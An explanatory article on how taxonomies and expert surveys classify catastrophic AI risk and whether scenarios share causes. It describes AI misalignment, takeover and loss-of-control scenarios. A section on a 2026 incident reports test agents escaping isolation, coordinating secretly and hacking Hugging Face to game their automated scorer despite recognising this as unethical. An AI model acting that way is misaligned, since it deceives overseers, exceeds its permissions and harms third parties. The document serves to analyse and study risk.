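# How expert surveys and taxonomies classify catastrophic AI risk, and whether the scenarios share a cause

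## What is an AI catastrophe scenario, and what does it mean for two scenarios to share a cause?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will cause harm on a very large scale, or help people to cause it. Researchers mostly discuss it through *scenarios*, which describe a course of events that ends in catastrophe. For example, an AI system might escape its developers' control and take over, a terrorist might make a virus with a chatbot's help, automated systems might hurry two nuclear powers into war, or people might hand one decision after another to machines until they no longer control their own societies. Some researchers sort such scenarios into a *taxonomy*, a set of categories based on a stated principle. Others ask experts how likely each scenario is.

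Surveys and taxonomies both leave open how separate the scenarios are. Four entries on a list may be four different dangers or four descriptions of the same one, and even different dangers can share a cause. This affects where research money should go, since work on a shared cause could reduce several risks at once, each by an amount that depends on how much the cause contributes to it. It also affects how to read a survey, because adding up the percentages for overlapping scenarios counts some futures twice.

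### How large a harm?

*Catastrophe* means very large harm, but studies set different thresholds for it, so a percentage for "catastrophe" means little without its threshold. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, set the threshold at more than one million deaths, more than 100 billion US dollars in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a whole civilisation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* concerns epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers only events that kill all or almost all humans. A software failure that killed no one would count as a catastrophe in the first study if the financial losses were large enough, while a plague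 that killed a billion people would fall outside the third.

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) divide it into extinction, an irrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people lose their influence over the long-term future but may still live in comfort. The exact definition is disputed. The philosopher Hilary Greaves surveys rival definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) because it is "not completely clear what this notion amounts to". One open question is whether the loss is of potential or of expected value, meaning how good the future was likely to be on average.

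A catastrophe could kill most people and still fall far short of extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, describes his team's search for ways AI could wipe out humanity. They concluded that even launching all of the world's nuclear warheads, more than 12,000, would probably leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. The team could not rule out extinction through a combination of engineered pathogens, or through the secret mass production of very strong greenhouse gases, but both would be extremely hard to carry out. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, an argument that a scenario would end in extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all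 fail, and evidence for the scenario's early steps is not evidence for the later ones.

### Outcome, event, agent, condition

The names of AI risks refer to different kinds of things. Mass death is an *outcome*. A pandemic is an *event* that causes it. A terrorist or an AI system is an *agent* that sets off the event, and a race between AI developers is a *background condition* that makes the agent's task easier or a mistake more likely. Lists of risks often mix these kinds. For example, the 24 risks that Saeri and colleagues asked about include "competitive dynamics", which is a background condition, and a category for weapons and cyberattacks, which are things people do. Both could be part of the same chain of events.

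Safety engineers have separate terms for the start and end of such a chain. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains them using nuclear reactors. The "top event" is the outcome to avoid, such as damage to the reactor core. A fault tree starts there and works backwards to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could produce it. An "initiating event" is where an accident starts, such as a loss of coolant. An event tree works forwards from it to the possible outcomes, branching at each safety system that might work or fail. These methods transfer badly to AI in one respect, because they require engineers to list in advance the ways a system might fail, and nobody can yet do that for a general-purpose AI system.

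People explaining an accident can easily stop at its most immediate cause. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes the Uber self-driving car that killed a person in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who might cut the project. Reducing that pressure might have prevented the death, while improving the vision software would not have.

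"Loss of control" and "AI takeover" also name outcomes without specifying what caused them, although they sound like causes. In an *AI takeover*, AI systems gain control over the future and humans lose it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. It allows for several ways this could begin, including people deliberately releasing a highly autonomous system and AI slowly gaining influence over the economy, culture and government.

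### Misalignment, misuse and structural risk

Three terms for causes recur in the literature. *Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the example of a system whose confident answers pass every check by its human overseers, even though the system has information showing that the answers are wrong. *Misuse* means that people deliberately use AI to cause harm, as when a hacker uses an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure.

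*Structural risk* is harm that arises from how many actors, institutions and AI systems interact, without any one of them intending it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is nuclear deterrence. If AI made it much easier to track missile submarines, each state would fear losing its ability to strike back, and in a crisis even a state with purely defensive aims would feel pressure to shoot first. Such a war could start without a malfunction or a malicious actor, and the fighting need not involve AI.

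"Accident" is the field's least consistently used term. In 2019 Zwetsloot and Dafoe used it for any harm from a system that behaves in unintended ways, including misalignment. Shah and colleagues call such harm misalignment only if the system causes it knowingly, in a very broad sense of "know", and otherwise call it a mistake. For example, a system that runs a power grid makes a mistake if it overloads a line because it has no information that the line needs repair. Below, "accident" refers only to harm that neither a person nor an AI system aimed to cause.

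### One pandemic, three beginnings

Suppose an engineered virus kills ten million people. At least three different stories could lie behind that one outcome.

- A misaligned AI system has acquired a goal that people stand in the way of. It places orders with laboratories under false names, persuades a few workers to help, and releases the virus.
- A human attacker wants to kill. He gets an AI system to talk him through the laboratory steps that used to defeat him. The system has no goals of its own in the matter and does what its user asks.
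- A vaccine laboratory asks an AI system which variants of a virus are safe to handle. The system wrongly predicts that one of them will spread poorly, the staff take light precautions, and it gets out.

Taxonomies place these scenarios under different headings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists biological risks under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions, so the misaligned system's virus could fit under both. Saeri and colleagues similarly note that an AI system that helps to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both weapons and "dangerous capabilities", since such capabilities can do mass harm through misuse, misalignment or failure. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* classifies scenarios by whether anyone meant to kill and, if so, whether it was a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself, which puts the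 three pandemics in three separate categories.

Which stories are possible depends on the size of the harm. All three could cause ten million deaths. Vermeer's team, which looked only at extinction, held that none of its scenarios could happen by accident and that each would be immensely hard to carry out. In the pathogen scenario, for instance, the AI system would still have to reach communities that isolate themselves. A study of catastrophes and a study of extinction can therefore find different causes without contradicting each other.

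### Four things people mean by "the same cause"

One scenario may be a **variant** of another, differing in little more than whether a misaligned AI system kills with a virus or with drones. *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, published by the research group AI Impacts in 2024, contains ten arguments and a warning that they are "often not pointing to independent scenarios or using independent evidence". One argument is based on computer games, where AI opponents increasingly beat people. Another is based on orangutans, which humans dominate because humans are cleverer. Both end with AI systems in charge of the world, so a reader persuaded by both has more reason to fear a single scenario. A third argument appeals to expert opinion and describes no course of events.

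Two scenarios may have a **shared precondition**, something that both require but that does not by itself cause either. Vermeer's essay in Scientific American lists four things an AI system would need in order to wipe out humanity, whether by nuclear weapons, pathogens or greenhouse gases. It would need the objective of causing extinction, control of the key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep going once its human support was gone. The last three are preconditions in this sense, since a system could have them all and harm nobody. The objective, by contrast, would turn those abilities against people, and the important question is whether it came from a flaw in training or from a person who wrote it in.

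A **common cause** is one factor that makes several scenarios more likely and whose removal would make all of them less likely. A race between developers is a plausible example. If a company cuts its testing short to launch before a rival, it may miss an unintended goal in its system, ship a weak filter against requests for bioweapons, and overlook the error that later misleads the vaccine laboratory. The three pandemics would then share a cause, even if they started years apart in different places. Misalignment is the other leading candidate, and it would apply to a wider range of scenarios than pandemics.

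Finally, two scenarios may share an **initiating failure**, a single event from which they diverge. For example, thieves who steal the weights of an advanced model, the file of numbers that makes it work, might use it to design a virus, or they might run it without the monitoring that had kept its unintended goals in check. Better security would have prevented both scenarios, but it would not prevent similar ones that begin another way. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that blocking one step lowers the risk from its own pathway, but that we can conclude little about total risk until someone has examined the other pathways.

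### The counterfactual test

In most of these cases, we can tell whether scenarios share a cause by asking which of them would become less likely if one factor were removed and everything else stayed the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use such counterfactuals to identify structural risk, where a change in one agent's behaviour would leave the danger about the same. The test uses an intervention because two things can rise together without one causing the other. For this purpose, Jackson and colleagues point to the causal models of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which include a method for predicting the effects of deliberate changes.

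The table below applies the test to the three pandemics. Its entries are judgments about an invented case, and the row on the race assumes that racing cuts testing short.

| Factor taken away | Misaligned system | Human attacker | Laboratory accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's unintended goal | Far less likely | No change, or more likely | No change |
| The attacker's wish to kill | No change | Does not happen | No change |
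| Sale of synthetic DNA without checks on the buyer | Less likely | Less likely | Little change, since a genuine laboratory passes the checks |
| AI skill with pathogens | Less likely | Less likely | Less likely |
| The race between developers | Less likely | Less likely | Less likely |

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top general forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the chance of one in 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, and 0.4% if models were also protected against attempts to trick them and the law required screening of DNA orders. These are opinions about hypothetical situations, and they cover only human-caused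 epidemics, not catastrophes caused by a misaligned system. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that a model had already done so by April 2025. By the experts' own reasoning, the 1.5% estimate is now more relevant than the 0.3% baseline.

The table's last two rows look alike because the test does not distinguish a shared precondition from a common cause. Even "AI exists" would pass for every AI scenario, which makes passing uninformative. It helps to ask what else must go wrong once the factor is in place. AI skill with pathogens does no harm until somebody attacks, a system acquires a bad goal, or a laboratory makes a mistake. A race makes those failures more frequent. The distinction is not sharp, since a skill that lets many more people attempt an attack also raises the odds that one of them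 will, as the biosecurity forecasts suggest.

Removing one factor can also increase another risk, which is why the top row of the attacker's column includes "or more likely". Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, since a system that reliably does what its user wants is also more useful to a murderer. If they are right, misalignment cannot be the common cause of every scenario, because fixing it with those techniques would make some scenarios more likely. They also think that alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle, so whether misalignment counts as a common cause depends on which method is used to fix it.

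## By what principles do taxonomies sort AI risks?

Every taxonomy needs a rule for deciding which risks belong together. A terrorist's engineered virus belongs with a hacker's attack on a power grid if risks are grouped by who meant harm, but with a virus that escaped from a laboratory by mistake if they are grouped by the kind of harm that results. Most well-known AI taxonomies use some version of the first rule, though they differ in how far back they trace the causes of harm, and several switch rules partway through.

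### Misuse, accidents and structure

In 2019 most people in the field divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories "tend to focus only on the last step in a causal chain". Policymakers therefore think about a malicious user's motives and access to the technology, or about the competence and caution of engineers whose system behaved unexpectedly. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a third category, structure, which is the source of the structural risks described earlier. They suggest that after an avalanche it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

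Their historical example is the First World War. On one prominent but still debated reading, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn largely defensive decisions into a continental war. The railways worked as intended and nobody misused them, so a list of only misuse and accidents would omit their contribution.

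Structural causes can work in two directions. AI can change the environment in which people compete, as with the missile submarines, and that environment can also change how people build and use AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote the American defence official Bob Work, who thought his country would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from fighting at machine speed. Any accident that followed would also have a structural cause, as the Uber crash did. Zwetsloot and Dafoe accordingly call misuse, accident and structure "perspectives", and all three can apply to the same event.

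Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind group risks by the kind of defence each needs, which depends mainly on who the adversary is. Their four areas are misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. In misuse, the adversary is the user, so a developer restricts access to dangerous abilities and watches for attempts to get at them. In misalignment, the adversary is the AI system, so the developer tries to train better goals into it and limits what it can do, as a company would with an employee it did not trust. Mistakes have no adversary, and ordinary safety engineering such as testing should catch most of them. Structural risks come from incentives and culture, and often require new norms or institutions that no developer can supply alone.

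The DeepMind paper leaves the last two areas out of its plans. It excludes structural risks for that reason, and mistakes because its authors think they are much less likely to cause severe harm. They say the four areas are "not a categorization", since the areas do not cover everything and they overlap. They give the example of a misaligned system recruiting a criminal to help it steal its own weights.

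DeepMind's categories also have no clear place for harm that the developer intends. If a government built an AI system to kill people and it did, the deaths would not count as misuse or misalignment, which both involve harm the developer did not want. Nor would they be a mistake or obviously a structural risk. This gap makes sense in a plan that a developer wrote for its own use, but it would be serious in a general account of AI catastrophe.

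The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks under three main headings. Malicious use covers criminal uses of AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks cover effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. The main headings are based on how a harm comes about, while most of the entries under them are based on what the harm is or which part of life it affects. A gradual loss of human influence could fit under malfunctions, as a loss of control, or under systemic risks, as a threat to human autonomy. A race between developers has no heading of its own among the risks.

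### When no one in particular is responsible

Critch and Russell's *TASRA* (2023), short for a taxonomy and analysis of societal-scale risks from AI, starts from accountability: whose actions lead to the risk, whether those people act as one, and whether they mean to do it. Critch and Russell thought that technical research had concentrated too much on a single misaligned system. They arranged their questions as a decision tree, on the model of the engineers' fault tree, so that the answers at each branch cover every possibility and every harm ends up somewhere. The tree has six endpoints:

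1. **Diffusion of responsibility.** Many parties build or use the technology, and none of them is primarily responsible for the harm.
2. **Bigger than expected.** The creators did not expect their system to have a large effect on society, as when something leaks from a laboratory.
3. **Worse than expected.** The creators wanted a large effect and expected a good one.
4. **Wilful indifference.** The creators knowingly let harm happen as a side effect of seeking profit or influence.
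5. **Criminal weaponisation.** Criminals use AI to do harm on purpose.
6. **State weaponisation.** A state does so, in war or against its own people. The murderous government that slips through DeepMind's definitions belongs here.

A taxonomy can cover every risk without being useful. Critch and Russell give the example of sorting disasters by whether the day of the month is a prime number. They judge a taxonomy by whether it reveals new risks or suggests ways to intervene. By that standard, their most valuable category is diffusion of responsibility, which earlier schemes tended to miss because they assumed that each system had a creator with one clear intention.

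One real example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People were able to reverse that damage. The "production web" is a fictional example in which the damage cannot be undone. Competing companies hand their management over to software because automated firms are faster and cheaper. Firms that keep human managers fail, and the automated ones trade more and more with each other, until mines, factories and freight companies form a loop that can run without people. By the time everyone agrees that this loop is harming humanity, people depend on it for their basic needs and cannot stop it from using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

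This story has two plausible causes. The companies pursue objectives that do not match human well-being, which sounds like misalignment, but people handed over control because of competition. *TASRA* classifies the story as diffusion of responsibility, which is compatible with either cause. Shah and colleagues would probably call it structural, since they put most failures involving many people and many AI systems in that category and reserve "misalignment" for a system that goes against its developer's intent. Someone using a broader definition of misalignment could count the same story as evidence that misalignment is the main danger. The dispute would be partly about words, although removing the competition and correcting the objectives would still be different projects.

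### Sources of danger

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts four sources of catastrophe by "proximate" cause, meaning the cause nearest to the harm. Malicious use, such as terrorists using AI to create a pathogen, is the intentional cause. Military or commercial AI races are the environmental or structural cause. Organisational risks are the accidental cause, and arise where an institution's poor safety practices allow a catastrophic accident. Rogue AIs are the internal cause. They might come about through proxy gaming, in which a system pursues a measurable stand-in for what people wanted, or goal drift, in which its goals change over time.

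The separate category for organisations is helpful because it draws attention to the laboratory as well as the machine. But a race can be a remote cause of harm. Suppose a company racing its competitors spends too little on information security, a thief takes its model, and a terrorist uses the model to make a virus. This one catastrophe involves all of the first three sources. The terrorist is the proximate cause, the poor security is a step further back, and the race is further back still. Someone who had to choose one category would probably choose malicious use, which would leave the race out of the classification.

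Sam Clarke's forum post *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* (2022) deals only with existential risk, the "x-risk" of its title, and sorts by the part that AI plays. Clarke introduced it as a quick attempt that did not fully satisfy him. It has four branches:

- Misaligned AI systems seek power because power helps with almost any objective, and humanity permanently loses its own.
- AI worsens other sources of existential catastrophe. It could help a small group to rule indefinitely, let competition shape a future over which people have no real influence, or lock in mediocre values. It could also make engineered pathogens or full-scale nuclear war more likely.
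- AI worsens *risk factors*, conditions that leave humanity less able to deal with existential threats. Clarke's examples are conflict and a decline in people's ability to find out what is true.
- Powerful AI systems come into conflict with each other and cause suffering on an enormous scale, for instance by carrying out threats.

War appears in two of these branches. A war severe enough to end civilisation is a source of existential catastrophe, while a lesser war that destroys trust between countries is a risk factor. Both could start in the same way, so the classification depends on how bad the war gets. When a reader suggested that dangerous technologies were also risk factors, Clarke replied that he had meant only technologies that cause the catastrophe themselves, and admitted that the boundary was fuzzy. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh instead distinguishes decisive catastrophes,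 which happen abruptly, from accumulative ones, which build up.

### The MIT AI Risk Repository

By 2024 there were so many taxonomies that researchers began to classify their contents. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collected the risks named in existing frameworks into one database, based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, the first version held 777 risks from 43 frameworks. The March 2026 version holds 1,725 risks from 74.

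Slattery and colleagues found that the frameworks either explained how, when or why risks arise without naming particular harms, or listed hazards and harms without exploring their causes. A single scheme could not cover both kinds, so the team built two and applied each to the whole database.

The *causal taxonomy* describes a risk by three features. **Entity** is whether a human or an AI system causes the risk by a decision or action. **Intent** is whether the harm is an expected or unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal. **Timing** is whether the risk occurs before or after deployment, the point at which a developer releases a system for use. Each feature also has an "other" option, for risks that fit both descriptions or that the source describes too vaguely to classify. The human attacker with the virus would be *human, intentional, post-deployment*. A misaligned system already in use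 that released the same virus would be *AI, intentional, post-deployment*. The vaccine laboratory is harder to classify. The AI system made the wrong prediction, but people relaxed their precautions, so a coder could reasonably choose either "AI" or "other" for the entity.

To code a risk, one member of the team reads the wording in the original framework, picks one option for each feature, and discusses difficult cases with colleagues. Coders code each risk as the author presented it and try not to guess what the author meant. The team coded 1,480 of the 1,725 entries. Most of the rest gave too little information or did not describe a risk. For example, one framework listed "Governance - Regulation" without explaining what the danger was.

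Of the coded risks, 42% are attributed to AI systems, 38% to humans (the paper also gives 37%) and 21% to "other" causes. Intentional and unintentional risks each make up 35%, and intent is unclear for the remaining 30% or so. Most risks (62%) occur after deployment, while 13% occur before it and 25% span both periods or have no stated time.

These percentages describe what people have written about AI risk. The repository contains no probabilities or measures of severity, and a risk that ten frameworks discuss can enter the database ten times. Slattery and colleagues put too much weight on the figures when they suggest that regulators could address the 37% of risks attributed to humans through training requirements and the 42% attributed to AI through technical standards. The entity figures mostly show whom framework writers tend to hold responsible. If a framework described the Uber crash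 as a car failing to brake, a coder would choose "AI", although the remedy lay with the people who had switched the brake off.

The coding is also uncertain. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that one person coded each risk and that they have not formally tested whether outsiders would make the same choices. They add that many risks come from interactions between people and AI systems, so choosing between "human" and "AI" simplifies them.

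The *domain taxonomy* sorts the same database into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security vulnerabilities and attacks on AI systems |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of a shared sense of reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud and manipulation |
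| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance; loss of human agency |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

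Slattery and colleagues intended this taxonomy to record consequences, but several subdomains are causes. Competitive dynamics and governance failure are background conditions, dangerous capabilities are a precondition for many kinds of harm, and an AI system pursuing its own goals is a case of misalignment, whatever harm results. The mixture arose because the team started from an existing taxonomy of language model harms, which had six areas, and added categories for the many risks in the database that did not fit. Those risks most often concerned AI safety, security vulnerabilities, and competition or other failures of governance.

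Coding risks by domain can also hide overlap. According to the paper, many risks belong to several domains, but its coders put each one only in the most relevant place. Saeri and colleagues later gave the same list of 24 subdomains to their 272 experts.

The repository is most useful for finding gaps. The average framework covers only eight of the 24 subdomains, and none covers more than 20. Multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact, appear in 7% of frameworks. An organisation can compare its own plans with the full list. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI similarly gives developers a list of risks to assess, though a shorter one.

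### Classifying the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The tests used agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, and OpenAI meant to isolate them from the internet and, for these tasks, from each other. The agents got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they obtained limited private data. The attack is a good test of the taxonomies because investigators have published so much about it, though it was not a catastrophe by any of the thresholds described earlier.

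Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Accounts of the agents' aims changed over the following weeks. In late July Fortune (2026) reported that the models had no malicious intent and might not have regarded their search for test answers as cheating. In August OpenAI said that attempts to cheat by looking up solutions had been a primary driver. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them. They also found that agents had recognised, in the reasoning they wrote as they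 worked, that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Most agents active on the board at the height of the attack joined in anyway, though OpenAI's logs show that some refused.

The test's set-up also mattered, because OpenAI had not applied all the safeguards it uses in its public products. OpenAI later ran tests with the public version of ChatGPT's instructions and software, which could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Some tasks may also have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

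OpenAI's own conduct is also part of the explanation. An OpenAI team had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. It is unknown whether pressure to release new models contributed. OpenAI ran the tests partly to decide what safeguards its models needed before release, but its account does not list haste or competition among the causes. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the company handled the warnings.

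The next table applies the published definitions to these facts. The choices are judgments, and another reader might make some of them differently.

| Scheme | Best fit | Close rival | What the best fit leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accident | Structure | The agents' aims |
| Shah and colleagues | Misalignment | Structural risk | The test set-up and the missed warnings |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malfunctions (loss of control) | Malicious use (cyberattacks) | The agents' aims and the test set-up |
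| *TASRA* | Bigger than expected | Wilful indifference | The agents' aims |
| *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* | Rogue AIs | Organisational risks, which fit equally well | Whichever half of the story is not chosen |
| Slattery and colleagues, causal | AI, intentional, pre-deployment | "Other" for the entity | The test set-up and the missed warnings |
| Slattery and colleagues, domain | AI pursuing its own goals | Multi-agent risks, which fit about equally well | The test set-up and the missed warnings |

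The DeepMind definitions distinguish misalignment from a mistake by what the agents knew. Fortune's early account suggested a mistake, but the written reasoning that Wijk and colleagues studied points clearly to misalignment, so the new evidence changed the event's category. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's older scheme would have needed no correction, because it counts both mistakes and misalignment as accidents. However, it therefore does not distinguish an agent that sets out to cheat from a car that fails to see a pedestrian.

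The attack also looks like a structural risk, because hundreds of agents were influencing one another. But Shah and colleagues reserve that term for harms that no single change to a system's alignment or safety controls would have prevented. OpenAI believes its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on these tests. If so, that one control might have been enough to prevent the harm, and misalignment is the better classification.

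The Hugging Face intrusion fits two categories in Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside's scheme equally well. The agents pursued aims that OpenAI had not given them, which suggests rogue AI, and OpenAI tested them with weak safeguards after failing to act on warnings, which suggests organisational failure. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that the company considered the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security. Choosing one category would misrepresent what happened, since either better-aligned agents or better precautions might have prevented the attack.

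*TASRA*'s classification depends on what the creators expected and knew. OpenAI was testing an internal model in what it believed was a sealed environment, so the effect on the outside world was bigger than expected. "Wilful indifference" would apply only if the company had knowingly accepted the harm. According to OpenAI, the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know about the message board, although colleagues had seen signs of it in May. There is therefore no simple answer to whether "OpenAI knew", even though *TASRA* treats a company as a single creator.

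The repository's causal code also requires interpretation. The break-in was intentional if the code refers to the agents' intent, since it was an expected result of what they were trying to do, but unintentional if it refers to OpenAI's, since the company did not expect it. The timing is pre-deployment, because the model behind most of the attack was for internal research only. Pre-deployment risks, at 13%, are the ones existing frameworks discuss least, and only 7% of frameworks include multi-agent risks, the other domain category that might fit the attack. Clarke's scheme excludes the attack because it covers only existential risks. However, the agents collected passwords and access as a means to other ends, which resembles, on a small scale, the power-seeking in his first branch.

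None of the best-fitting categories would cover pressure to deploy, even if evidence of it emerged later. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's "structure", Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside's "AI races" and the repository's "competitive dynamics" are all meant to cover such pressure. But a coder who must choose one category will usually choose the one for the agents' behaviour, because that behaviour is closer to the harm.

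### Cause, outcome or both

How a taxonomy classifies the three pandemics shows what kind of rule it follows. They have the same outcome but different beginnings, so a taxonomy that sorts purely by outcome would put them in the same category. If the human attacker used a propaganda campaign instead of a virus, a taxonomy that sorts purely by cause would still put his attack in the same category as before.

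On this test, five of the schemes sort by cause: Zwetsloot and Dafoe, Shah and colleagues, *TASRA*, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* and the repository's causal taxonomy. All five would separate the pandemic caused by an attacker from the one caused by a misaligned system, and none would put the attacker in a different category if he switched to propaganda. *TASRA* departs slightly from sorting by cause, because its categories "bigger than expected" and "worse than expected" compare the outcome with what the creators expected.

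The other three schemes mix the two principles. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the attacker stays under malicious use but moves from biological risks to manipulation. The repository's domain taxonomy also moves him, from weapons to disinformation, but it puts the three pandemics in separate categories: weapons, AI pursuing its own goals, and lack of capability or robustness. A list of consequences would keep them together. Clarke puts the attacker and the laboratory accident together under dangerous biotechnology but the misaligned system in a separate branch. None of the eight schemes sorts by outcome alone, unlike the division of existential catastrophe into extinction, collapse and permanent disempowerment.

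Even the schemes that sort by cause cannot show how many independent causes there are. If a race between developers led one company to release a misaligned system and another to lose its model to a terrorist, DeepMind's scheme would classify the first as misalignment and the second as misuse, without recording the race that caused both.

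## What did the 2021 survey of AI safety researchers find?

Taxonomies group related risks but don't estimate how likely each one is. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reports an August 2020 survey of people who work on AI safety, the technical side of preventing AI disasters, and on AI governance, the political side. The researchers asked respondents to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely it was that each of five scenarios was the one that had happened.

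The survey went to 135 researchers, most of them at organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Seventy-five (56%) replied.

### Probabilities that assume a catastrophe

The answers are conditional probabilities, so they apply only to futures in which the catastrophe happens. For example, a researcher might think that AI leads to an existential catastrophe in 100 of 1,000 equally likely futures, and that the catastrophe is a war in 20 of those 100. She would answer 20% for war, even though she puts the overall chance of such a war at 2%. A more pessimistic colleague who expects catastrophe in 500 of the futures, and war in 100 of those, would also answer 20%.

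The survey's main results therefore show how respondents divided up the risk, regardless of its total size. Their estimates of the total ranged from 0.1% to 100%, with a median of about 10%, according to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post based on the unpublished full paper. Respondents at opposite ends of that range could have divided up the risk identically.

The survey defined an existential catastrophe "due to AI" broadly, as one that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. AI could be the direct cause or a necessary contributing factor. The definition also covers a future in which people survive but use AI so poorly that they fall permanently and drastically short of their potential.

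### The five scenarios

Clarke and colleagues chose the scenarios that had been most prominent in earlier discussions. Their descriptions were short:

- **"Superintelligence".** A single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of dominating the world, and the future ends up containing very little of what people value. The name comes from a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The survey's authors later thought it was probably a mistake to use it, since the book describes many other scenarios too.
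- **"What failure looks like", part 2.** Developers accidentally train several AI systems to seek influence. Once the systems are capable enough they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future. Both this scenario and the next come from an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.
- **"What failure looks like", part 1.** AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about, and humans permanently lose some of their influence. The description excludes any future in which "Superintelligence" or part 2 also happens.
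- **War.** People fight a war that AI has made worse, and it causes an existential catastrophe that would not have happened without AI. The proximate cause is something people do deliberately, such as using nuclear weapons.
- **Misuse.** One or more people or groups cause the catastrophe by intentionally misusing AI. The description excludes misuse during a war that would not have happened without AI.

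A sixth option, "other scenarios", was a *catch-all category* for anything the other five did not cover. The survey also asked respondents not to give an estimate for any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

### No scenario stood out

The median answer for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other scenarios" it was 20%. The means were higher, at 15% to 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "other", because some respondents gave very high numbers. Astral Codex Ten concluded that no scenario was a clear favorite and that people in the field lack a unified picture of what will go wrong.

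Respondents disagreed widely, even though the medians were similar. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. The interquartile range, which is the spread of the middle half of answers, varied from 15 to 31 percentage points across scenarios. For "Superintelligence", the middle half of answers ran from 5% to 20%.

Clarke and colleagues compare this disagreement with an extreme case. If the respondents had formed six equal camps, each certain of a different option, the average distance from the mean would have been about 28 points. The actual figure was between 9 and 18, depending on the scenario, so respondents disagreed substantially but were well short of total polarisation.

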